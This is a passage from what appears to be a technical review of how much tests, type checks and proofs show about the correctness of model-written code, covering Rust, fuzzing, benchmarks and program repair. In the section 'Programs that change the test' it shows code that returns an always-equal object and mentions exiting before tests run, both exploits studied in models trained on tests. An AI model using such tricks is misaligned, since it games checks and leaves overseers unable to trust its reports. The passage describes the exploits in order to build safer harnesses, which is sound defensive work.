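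It is weaker evidence against constraints in general. Biagiola and colleagues also tried a constraint that covers the whole syntax of TOML, a simple language for configuration files. It raised the share of Gemma-2-2B's outputs that exactly matched the reference answer from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen-2.5-32B improved by one point, and the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B stayed at 62.5%. They then changed the constraint to forbid the optional space before an equals sign. This doesn't limit what a TOML file can express, but the 80B model's score fell to 1.9%.

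Another approach is to train the model to satisfy the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the constraint's type checker accepted a program and 0 otherwise. With the constraint on, training raised Qwen-2.5-32B's HumanEval pass rate from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.3% it reached with neither the constraint nor the training. Without the constraint, training raised Gemma-2-2B's compile rate from 91.8% to 97.9% but lowered its pass rate from 35.7% to 32.8%. The team attributes the drop to the reward, which favours well-typed programs whether or not they are correct. Qwen-2.5-32B's unconstrained pass rate barely changed.

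Huang and colleagues argue that filtering tokens can't teach a model how types work. In one example, a model had to return the first odd number in a Java list, and used a variable that didn't exist. A type constraint prevented that error, but the model then wrote a different wrong program that was well typed. Their system, TyFlow, trains a model to build a program alongside a proof that it is well typed, by choosing which typing rule to apply at each step. TyFlow eliminated type errors under the rules they implemented, and increased the number of programs that passed all their tests.

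*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) avoids the incomplete type checker by using the real compiler. The tool takes a half-written Rust program, closes any open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders of suitable types, and compiles the result. If the compiler reports an error, the model receives the message and can revise what it has already written, which token filtering doesn't allow. The method doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works with models available only through an API. The team tested seven models on translating C to Rust and on using recently changed libraries. The early feedback reduced compile errors and improved functional correctness in most combinations of model and task, compared with compiling only complete files.

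## What memory safety excludes and what it leaves

Rust's compiler also checks much of what a program does with memory. A program is memory safe if it reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use at that moment. An out-of-bounds access breaks this rule by going past the end of a list or other object. A use after free breaks it by following a pointer to memory the program has already given back, which may now hold something else. In C, both are undefined behaviour, and attackers often use them to read secrets or take over a program. Rust also aims to rule out data races, in which two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory without coordinating and at least one writes to it.

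Python and Java prevent the first two errors mostly at run time. They check every list position before using it, and they free memory only once nothing refers to it. This takes time and memory, which is one reason people still write operating systems and browsers in C and C++. Rust's compiler does most of this work instead.

### Ownership and borrowing

Every value in Rust has an owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Passing a list to a function can hand over ownership, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable. Code can also borrow a value through a reference, which may not outlast the value. At any moment, a value can have either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it.

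These four lines break the borrowing rule:

```
let mut xs = vec![3, 1, 2];
let m = &xs[1];
xs.push(4);
println!("{}", m);
```

The second line borrows the element at position 1, and the third adds an element to the list. If the list has no spare room, `push` copies it to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, so `m` would point to freed memory. The borrow checker rejects the program because `push` changes the list while `m` is still in use, whether or not the list has room. Swapping the last two lines makes the program compile, while the equivalent C++ program compiles in either order.

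The same rule helps prevent data races, because a thread can't write to a value while another thread holds an ordinary reference to it. The rule doesn't prevent out-of-range list positions. The compiler usually can't tell how long a list will be, so the program checks each position against the length as it runs. If the position is too large, the program panics, meaning the thread stops with an error message.

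The borrow checker also rejects some safe programs. It won't let a program hold one reference for changing `xs[0]` and another for changing `xs[1]` at the same time, although the two elements don't overlap, because it doesn't keep track of positions. The standard library function `split_at_mut` gets around this by dividing a list into two parts that a program can change separately. Its implementation uses unsafe code because the borrow checker would otherwise reject it.

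### Unsafe code and RustBelt

Inside a block marked `unsafe`, a programmer can do a few things that Rust otherwise forbids, such as following a plain memory address that the borrow checker doesn't track. The programmer then has to make sure that the code stays memory safe. This version of the unsorted median skips the check on the position:

```
fn median(xs: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *xs.get_unchecked(xs.len() / 2) }
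}
```

The function compiles, and it is memory safe for every non-empty list. On an empty list, it reads memory outside the list. Its type doesn't indicate this, so someone who never writes `unsafe` could call it with an empty list and get undefined behaviour. Rust's guarantee for ordinary code therefore depends on all the unsafe code underneath it being correct.

*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) made this precise. It proved, for a simplified version of Rust, that a well-typed program without unsafe code never has undefined behaviour, and a computer checked the proof. This type soundness theorem also covers use of freed memory and data races. Almost every real program relies on unsafe code somewhere, if only in the standard library, so the paper also gives a condition for each library that uses unsafe code. If every such library meets its condition and the rest of the program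 is safe Rust, the whole program is memory safe.

The team proved the condition for several important parts of the standard library. They also found a bug in the library's lock, which lets threads take turns. The bug allowed a data race in safe code. The theorem is about the language's rules, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the compiler that enforces them. The simplified language also leaves out some of Rust, including traits, which let different types share an interface.

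### Checking memory while the program runs

Programmers can look for memory errors in C and C++ with AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that adds checks to the program. It puts forbidden zones around objects in memory, keeps freed memory out of use for a while, and stops the program if it accesses either. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (2025) describes sanitizers as "a kind of automatically-inserted assertions" and recommends combining them with fuzzing, which runs a program on many machine-generated inputs. For Rust, Miri interprets a program step by step and reports undefined behaviour, including violations of the borrowing rules inside unsafe blocks.

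Both tools are forms of dynamic analysis, so they check only what happens in a particular run. If no test calls the unsafe median function with an empty list, Miri reports no error, however many other lists the tests contain.

AddressSanitizer can also miss errors on paths that do run. A C++ list often reserves more memory than it needs, for example room for four elements when it has three. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* points out that AddressSanitizer can't detect a read of the fourth place, which is past the end of the list but still inside its block of memory. By default, AddressSanitizer also fills only the first 4 KiB of each new block with a recognisable pattern, and the article reports that this limit had concealed a number of bugs.

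### How many vulnerabilities memory safety prevents

The best evidence from a large product comes from Android, where Google has been writing new code in Rust instead of C and C++. Android had 223 memory safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 these vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

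Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million lines. The Rust case was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before any public release.

One case is very little to base a rate on, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. If we treat vulnerabilities as random and independent, a count of one is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, which is about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A more serious problem is that much of the Rust is new and may contain vulnerabilities nobody has found yet, while people have had many years to find the bugs in the older code. Even so, the Rust code would need to contain about 5,000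 undiscovered vulnerabilities to match the C and C++ rate.

Unsafe blocks do not seem to undo the benefit. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. At the C and C++ rate, they would contain around 200 vulnerabilities, but the real number seems to be much lower. Vander Stoep suggests this is because most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks, programmers keep the blocks small and separate, and reviewers look at them more carefully.

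Google's developers also undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. This suggests that Rust code has fewer faults of other kinds too, though teams may have chosen Rust for different work. Most of these programmers were Google engineers, so the numbers may not hold for code that a model writes.

### Safe programs that give wrong answers or stop

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety bugs, and neither are most ordinary bugs. In safe Rust, the median function that doesn't sort its input still returns 1 instead of 2 on [3, 1, 2], without breaking any memory rule. On an empty list it panics. This is an improvement over C, where the same function would read whatever was in memory at that position, but a panic can still do a lot of damage if other software depends on the program.

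On 18 November 2025, a panic in a Rust program took down a large part of the network of Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many other sites. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the company's account. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits used in scoring, and a database query produces a new file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows.

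The file normally listed about 60 features. The Rust program that read it had set aside memory for 200, and the new file had more than that. The program produced an error value instead of overrunning its memory. But the code that received the result called `unwrap`, which returns the value or panics if there was an error. It panicked, and visitors to sites that used Cloudflare started to see error pages. Traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30.

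Rust's type checker had worked as intended here. An operation that can fail returns a `Result`, which contains either a value or an error, and a program has to handle both possibilities before it can use the value. Calling `unwrap` is a legitimate way to do that, and a sensible one when an error is impossible or when stopping is the safest response. In this case, an error was possible and stopping was not the safest response. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that the program should have fallen back on validated defaults, which would have kept traffic flowing, with slightly out-of-date bot detection at worst.

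Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which gave every request a bot score of zero instead of returning errors. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. Memory safety has no bearing on which of these failures is worse. That depends on what Cloudflare wanted the program to do with a bad file, which belongs in the specification.

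### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Rewriting old C and C++ code in Rust is a lot of work, and a proof about the existing code can give some of the same assurance. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs as part of a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company. Rocq, a proof checker, verified each one, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

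The starting point was OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Libraries in OSS-Fuzz come with small test programs that take any string of bytes and pass it to the library. Fuzzing tries as many strings as time allows. The project turned 239 of these test programs into statements about all strings up to a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms, which amount to this for each test program:

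*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

The statement holds in a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. The program runs as a single thread, and all its library code is in one file. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that the proofs don't cover problems caused by multithreading, libraries loaded at runtime or hardware faults.

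The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't require a correct compiler, but they apply only to that compiled code. Compiling the same library for a laptop with a different processor produces a different program, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also covers only the parts of the library that the test program uses.

The project found real errors that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET reports hundreds, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It also reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

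For a test program that passes files to an XML reader like libexpat, a theorem of this form would mean that no file under 64 MB can crash the program. The library could still read XML incorrectly, since a library that ignored every file and reported an empty document would also satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also rules out failed assertions, which can make it stronger. Suppose a test program compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original. A proof that the assertion never fails then shows that the round trip works for every input up to the limit. How much a proof shows about whether a library works correctly therefore depends on what whoever wrote the fuzz test chose to check, often years earlier and for a different purpose.

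Claude also proved a much stronger statement about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library. According to OpenNET, the proof shows that the code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Few programs have a standard that precise. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification and model. They work for a company that sells verification, but the project supports their point. It could cover 123 libraries because the fuzz tests already supplied something to prove.

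### Code that works but isn't secure

Many security holes involve no crash or memory error. Suppose a web shop lets customers view an invoice by entering its number, and a model writes the page without checking whose invoice it is. The functional tests pass because customers can see their own invoices, but they can also see everyone else's. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

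Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) used *BaxBench* to measure how common security holes are in working code. They asked models to write the server side of small web applications, covering 28 scenarios in 14 programming frameworks, for 392 tasks in total. They ran functional tests on each program, then attacked it with exploits that security experts had designed for the scenario. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, passed the functional tests on roughly 60% of tasks. On average across models, the attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that had passed.

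The true share of insecure programs is probably higher, because a program that survived these attacks might still fall to another.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents on larger projects in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, which introduced a benchmark called SusVibes. They searched the history of open-source projects for features that human programmers had first written with a security hole and later fixed. In each of 200 tasks, they removed one of these features and asked an agent to write it again, then ran one set of tests for whether the feature worked and another for whether the hole was back. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure, so about five out of six working solutions were insecure. Adding hints about the possible vulnerability to the request didn't solve the problem.

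The SusVibes rate is a poor guide to how often generated code is insecure in general, because SusVibes deliberately uses tasks for which a human programmer had already written insecure code. BaxBench is a better guide to ordinary web applications. Both sets of results come from models that are now far behind the best, so current rates may be quite different. The results still show that a model can be fairly good at passing functional tests and leave most of its working code open to attack.

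Proofs can cover security rules of this kind if someone writes the rules down. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proved several such rules for the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which roughly means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a proof checker verified. The result also depends on about 26,000 lines that the checker takes as given, which state the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. The proofs cover a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

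## What passing a given set of tests shows

The proofs about open-source libraries covered every input up to 64 MB, but a test suite covers only the inputs someone put in it. A pass shows only that, for those inputs and in the environment where the tests ran, the outputs passed the check used to judge whether they were right. This check is called the oracle. In the median function's three tests, it compares the outputs with 7, 2 and 6.

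A statement of what a passing test shows should include the environment, because the result usually depends on more than the written input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, also counts configuration settings, database contents and the state of devices as test inputs. A program can pass a test on one machine and fail it on another that has a different version of a library, and both results can be accurate.

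Even the narrow claim can mislead unless the oracle is right, the runs are repeatable and the program hasn't interfered with the test.

### The oracle problem

A computer can easily generate a million lists of numbers to test a program, but finding out what the program should return for each one is harder. Testing researchers call this the oracle problem. A person can work out the median of five numbers, but if a program plans the shortest route for 500 deliveries, checking that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the route. People often write programs because they don't know the answer. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote in 1982 that a program is "non-testable" if it has no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether its output is correct, or if working out the right output is too difficult in practice.

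Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. An unsound oracle causes false passes, and an incomplete one causes false failures.

A small choice in an oracle's design can make it reject correct code or accept incorrect code. In Python, the median of [0.1, 0.2] is computed as 0.15000000000000002 because of rounding, so an oracle that checks for exactly 0.15 rejects a correct function. The usual fix is to accept any answer within some tolerance. But with a tolerance of 0.5, the oracle would accept the unsorted function's answer of 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], where the median is 2.5.

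Some oracles don't need an expected answer. A fuzzer typically treats any run that doesn't crash as a pass, so it would accept the unsorted median function on every non-empty list. Another oracle compares a program with its previous version, but this treats the old version's mistakes as correct.

If a model writes the tests as well as the program, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied this with programming requests that contained a false premise, using tests written by a model to choose among 64 candidate programs. Using more than five tests barely reduced the number of wrong choices, because the extra tests relied on the same false premise.

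### Flaky tests

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Common causes are timing, random numbers, network connections and the current date. The order of the tests can matter too:

```
data = [3, 1, 2]

def test_largest():
    data.sort()
    assert data[-1] == 3

def test_median():
    assert median(data) == 2
```

If `test_largest` runs first, it leaves the list sorted, and the median function that never sorts passes `test_median`. If `test_median` runs first, the function returns 1 and fails. A harness that ran the tests in random order would accept this wrong function about half the time. Creating a fresh list for each test would make the function fail in either order.

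Flakiness adds up quickly in a large suite. Suppose each of 100 tests fails 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the program. A correct program then passes the whole suite about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Many harnesses rerun a failed test and accept any pass. With up to three runs per test, the correct program passes 99.99% of the time.

But reruns also hide real faults that come and go, such as data races between threads. If such a fault makes one test fail half the time, the program has a 50% chance of passing that test in a single run, and an 87.5% chance if it gets up to three runs and needs to pass only once. Requiring ten passes in a row would catch the fault 99.9% of the time, but almost no correct program would pass 100 slightly flaky tests ten times each. Pass and fail results alone don't show whether the test or the program caused a failure.

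### Programs that change the test

Test harnesses often run the tests in the same process as the program, which gives the program a chance to affect them. This Python code never looks at its input:

```
class Anything:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def median(xs):
    return Anything()
```

Python lets a class define what `==` means for its objects, so `median` can return an object that compares as equal to everything. The test `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` then passes, as does any other test that uses `==` to compare the result of `median` with an expected value. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* lists this trick and exiting before the tests run among the exploits that researchers have studied in models trained on tests.

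*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checks, distinguishes errors caused by a program's access to its own checker from errors caused by weak tests. Adding more tests like this one wouldn't help, since `Anything()` passes them all. A safer harness runs the program in a separate process, accepts only plain data such as numbers, and does the comparison itself.

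### When a finite test suite proves correctness

Even if the oracle is right, the runs are repeatable and nothing has interfered, tests usually can't show that a program has no errors. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) gives conditions under which they can.

Their conditions apply to a criterion, which is a rule for what counts as an adequate test set. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, summarise them as follows:

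- Reliability: if the program passes one test set that meets the criterion, it passes every such set.
- Validity: if the program has an error, at least one test set that meets the criterion reveals it.

Together, reliability and validity imply that a program is correct if it passes one adequate set of tests. Reliability means that it would then pass every other adequate set, and validity means that at least one adequate set would reveal an error if the program had one.

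The unsorted median function shows why a criterion needs to be both reliable and valid. The criterion "three sorted lists of odd length" is reliable for this function but not valid, because the function passes every such set despite its error. "Any three non-empty lists" is valid but unreliable, because only some of these sets reveal the error. Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for a given program. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error but passes every set that meets the criterion, which makes the criterion reliable.

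The criterion "include every ordering of [1, 2, 3]" has both properties for the unsorted function, which always fails on [3, 1, 2]. The criterion isn't reliable for a function that fails only on lists of even length. So whether a criterion is good enough depends on the program's errors, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

No algorithm can produce a conclusive finite test set for every program, a result that Zhu and colleagues credit to Howden (1976). The proof is a variation on the one for Rice's theorem. The median function now runs D for only as many steps as its list has elements, and returns a wrong answer if D has stopped by then. The function always finishes, and it is correct exactly when D runs forever, so an algorithm that produced a conclusive finite test set for every such function would solve the halting problem.

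A finite set of tests can prove a particular program correct if someone supplies an extra argument. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) call a group of inputs homogeneous if the program is right on all of them or wrong on all of them, so one test per group is enough. The generic type `[a] -> a` gave us a similar guarantee, that a function picks the same position in every list of a given length. But someone has to prove that the groups are homogeneous, and Hamlet and Taylor conclude that the tests then add little to the proof.

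### The guarantee from random tests

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee but requires no knowledge of the program's errors. Suppose we draw n inputs independently from the distribution the program will meet in use, and the program is right on all of them. Let the failure probability q be the chance that the program is wrong on one input drawn this way.

The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)^n. Since 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), this chance is at most e^(−qn). If q were greater than ln(1/d)/n, the chance of n passes would be less than d. So after n passes we can conclude, with confidence 1 − d, that:

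q ≤ ln(1/d)/n

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3. A hundred passes therefore give a bound of 3%, and a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes. Even that may not be enough, because a service with a failure probability of one in 10,000 that handles a million requests a day would get about 100 of them wrong.

Passing 100 random tests gives 95% confidence that a program fails on at most 3% of inputs, meaning that a program with a higher failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The probability that a program that passed is within the 3% limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many of the programs we tested were bad.

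The nuclear industry has used this method. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes tests of the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. The final version went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim, at 99% confidence, that it fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The formula gives a slightly better bound of 0.92 failures in 1,000.

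A reactor's protection system suits the method unusually well. Engineers can list the events that should trigger it, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, and estimate how often each one happens. The system resets after every shutdown, so one run doesn't affect the next. It's easy to tell whether a test passed, because every simulated emergency should shut the reactor down. If a test fails, the engineers fix the software and start testing again from zero. By contrast, often nobody knows what inputs a function newly written by a model will receive, and a model that has seen the tests can fit its program to them.

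This method cannot show very high reliability, even under good conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that some aircraft equipment had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or roughly 340,000 years on a single machine.

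### Why hand-picked tests don't earn the bound

The formula applies only to random tests. The median function that never sorts passed three sorted lists of odd length and would also pass 100, and the formula would wrongly put its failure probability below 3%. If the real inputs are random orderings of five different numbers, the function is right on only one in five, so its failure probability is 80% and it would pass three random tests with probability 1/125.

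Benchmark tests are usually hand-picked, and there are often too few of them to give much confidence even if they were random. The MBPP benchmark has about three tests per problem. If a program passes three random tests, the exact upper bound on its failure rate, 1 − d^(1/n), is 63% at 95% confidence (d = 0.05, n = 3). MBPP+ has about 105 tests per problem, which would lower the bound to 2.8% if they were random.

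Hamlet and Taylor distinguish testing to gain confidence from testing to find failures. Tests meant to gain confidence have to resemble ordinary use, while strange inputs are better for finding failures. A tester who suspects that the function doesn't sort can expose the fault with the single list [3, 1, 2], and a random sample might never reveal a fault that appears only on lists of 10,000 numbers. Hamlet and Taylor consider well-chosen tests essential, especially against rare catastrophic failures, but they argue that passing a few of them adds little confidence about everyday use.

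### How likely passing code is to be correct

The random-testing bound applies to a single program chosen before testing. In code generation, a model often writes many programs and we keep the ones that pass the tests. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs that each fail on 3% of inputs. About 48 of them will pass 100 random tests, so every program we keep will be faulty.

What matters then is the share of passing programs that are correct. Let p be the share of the model's programs that are correct, and f the false-pass rate, the share of incorrect programs that the tests accept. Assume for now that the tests accept every correct program. The passing programs are then the correct ones, p, plus the incorrect ones that get through, (1 − p)f, so the chance that a passing program is correct is:

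p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If f = 0.1, the tests accept 10% of wrong programs. When a model gets 600 of 1,000 programs right, the tests accept those 600 and 40 of the 400 wrong ones, so 94% of the passing programs are correct. If the model gets only 50 of 1,000 right on a harder problem, the tests accept those 50 and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 34% of the passing programs are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a higher rate, 15.3%, for the original MBPP tests, measured against the extended ones.

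The tests are equally strict in both cases, but code that passes is much less likely to be correct on the hard problem. For that likelihood to reach 95%, the false-pass rate on the hard problem would have to fall from 10% to about 0.3%.

### The ceiling on resampling

A common way to use more computing power is to keep sampling programs until one passes the tests. Each attempt passes with probability s = p + (1 − p)f, and a program that passes is correct with probability p/s, whether it was the first attempt or the thousandth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N attempts, which in this case is:

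(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The result therefore approaches p/s, which is the formula from before. These are the numbers for the hard problem, with p = 0.05 and f = 0.1:

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt would be correct | We end up with a correct program | We end up with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
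| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 52% |
| 30 | 79% | 34% | 65% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% | 66% |

In 100 attempts the model would almost certainly write a correct program, but about two times in three a wrong program would pass the tests first.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these ceilings for models including the Llama 3.1 and Command families and GPT-4o. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. They counted a program as passing if it passed the original tests, and as correct if it also passed the extended tests in HumanEval+ or MBPP+. The weaker a model was, the more of its passing programs were wrong. Several weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not have matched it with any amount of resampling.

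Stroebl and colleagues assumed that programs that pass the extended tests are correct, and noted that the gaps would be larger if some were not. The extended tests can also reject correct programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* audited programs that had passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones, and could confirm that only about half were wrong. The true ceilings on MBPP may therefore be higher than the measured ones.

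Iyengar found that the false-pass rate f rises as models get better, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and a set of competition problems. Better models' wrong programs are presumably closer to right and so harder to catch. But better models also write fewer wrong programs, so their passing programs can still be more likely to be correct. If a weak model has p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, 81% of its passing programs are correct. For a better model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the figure is 97%.

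Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. They counted a correct program as +1, no program as 0, and a wrong program as a loss of up to 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing cost nothing. With a high enough loss, it was best to make no attempts.

A low limit on attempts makes sense because problems differ in difficulty. With a loss of 4 and f = 0.1, accepting a passing program is a good bet when p = 0.6 and a bad one when p = 0.05. The person running the model usually doesn't know which kind of problem they have. But the chance of five failures in a row is 0.6% on the easier problem and 46% on the harder one. If all five attempts fail, the problem is probably the harder kind, where accepting a later passing program is a bad bet.

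Averages across problems can therefore also be misleading. If half the problems have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.05, 83% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct. After unlimited resampling, every problem has a passing program, but only 64% of those programs are correct.

Computing power can still help if it is used for a better check. If the tests accept only a share t of the correct programs, replace f in the formula with f/t. Suppose a stricter suite rejects half of all correct programs but accepts only 1% of wrong ones. On the hard problem, the ceiling rises from 34% to 72%, although each attempt is less likely to pass. A strict check is therefore better than a lenient one when many attempts are available. Gupta and Joshi report a similar theoretical result, that the best achievable accuracy depends on how the check behaves when it is so strict that it accepts almost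 nothing wrong, and that this behavior can't be predicted from measurements with few samples.

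## Patches and programs that pass their tests but are wrong

Researchers were building automated program repair tools long before language models could write programs. Such a tool starts with a buggy program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. It tries one change after another until it finds a plausible patch, meaning one that passes every test, whether or not it is correct. When researchers later checked these patches more carefully, most turned out to be wrong. AI coding agents do much better, but some of their passing patches are also wrong. Estimates of the share range from under 1% to over 40%.

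### Patches that delete the feature

GenProg, one of the best-known repair tools, finds the statements that run during the failing tests and changes them by deleting code or copying code from elsewhere in the program. It favours changes that pass more tests, and keeps combining and altering them until one passes every test or time runs out. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

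Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the 414 patches behind this result. Only 110 really passed the tests, and only five of those, which fixed two bugs, were correct.

The other 304 had passed because of faults in the test scripts and the harness. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program ended normally, not the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the harness used the patched copy of PHP to run the test script itself, so a patch that made PHP crash could also crash the script. The harness counted some of these crashes as passes.

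The remaining 105 wrong patches did pass the tests. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches only removed functionality, for example by deleting a line or making a function return early. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed an overflow check from libtiff, which brought back a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

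Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three. GenProg, which uses a more elaborate search, had found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

The team also wrote a test to expose each wrong patch, so their verdicts don't depend only on their reading of the code. They repaired the harness, added the new tests and reran GenProg on the cases where it had produced wrong patches. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After the team added two more tests, GenProg found no patches that passed. The stronger suite stopped the false passes but didn't help GenProg write a correct patch. Another repair project could reach correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but only three of those patches were among the changes GenProg could make.

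### Judging a repair with tests the tool never saw

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues gave GenProg one test suite and judged its patches with another. They took this method from machine learning, where researchers train a model on some data and evaluate it on data they have held back. A model overfits if it does well on the first set but not on the second.

The researchers collected 998 buggy programs that students on an introductory C course had written for six small assignments. Each assignment had two test suites. The course instructor had written one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers produced the other mostly with KLEE, a tool that looks for inputs that together reach every branch of a reference solution.

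GenProg used all or part of the instructor's tests and found a plausible patch for about 60% of the student programs it tried to repair. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. Patches did better when GenProg was given more of the instructor's tests. But if a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, GenProg was about as likely to break something as to fix it. The students' own fixes also overfitted, with no statistically significant difference from GenProg's patches.

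These percentages come from tiny programs. They are also rough, because each held-out suite had ten tests or fewer, and failing one test lowers a patch's score by at least ten percentage points.

One of the assignments asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program handled every case except b < c < a, where it ended without returning anything. When GenProg used the six generated tests to repair it, one of the results was this, with the variables renamed:

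```
int med(int a, int b, int c) {
    if (a == b || a == c || (c < a && a < b)) return a;
    if (b < a) return c;
    if (b == c || (a < b && b < c) || (c < b && b < a)) return b;
    if (a < c && c < b) return c;
}
```

The test that had failed was (2, 0, 1), for which the correct answer is 1. It is the only one of the six tests in which b < a, so the patch can return c in every such case and still pass. GenProg also deleted a condition from the first `if` that had correctly handled b < a < c, and the patch still passed because no test covered that order.

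The instructor's suite includes all six orders of three different numbers:

| Input | Median | Student's program | Patched program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6, 8) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 8, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (6, 2, 8) | 6 | 6 | **8** |
| (6, 8, 2) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (8, 2, 6) | 6 | **no answer** | 6 |
| (8, 6, 2) | 6 | 6 | **2** |

For three different numbers in random order, the repair doubled the chance of failure, from one in six to one in three.

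GenProg produced another patch when run with the same six tests and a different random seed. This patch returns c whenever neither a nor b qualifies as the median, and it is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues call the program's equality checks incorrect, but if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Both patches pass all six tests, so the tests don't distinguish the correct repair from the incorrect one.

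### Eighty times as many tests for HumanEval

Early benchmarks for language models also had few tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 9.6 tests per problem in HumanEval and built a tool, EvalPlus, to add more.

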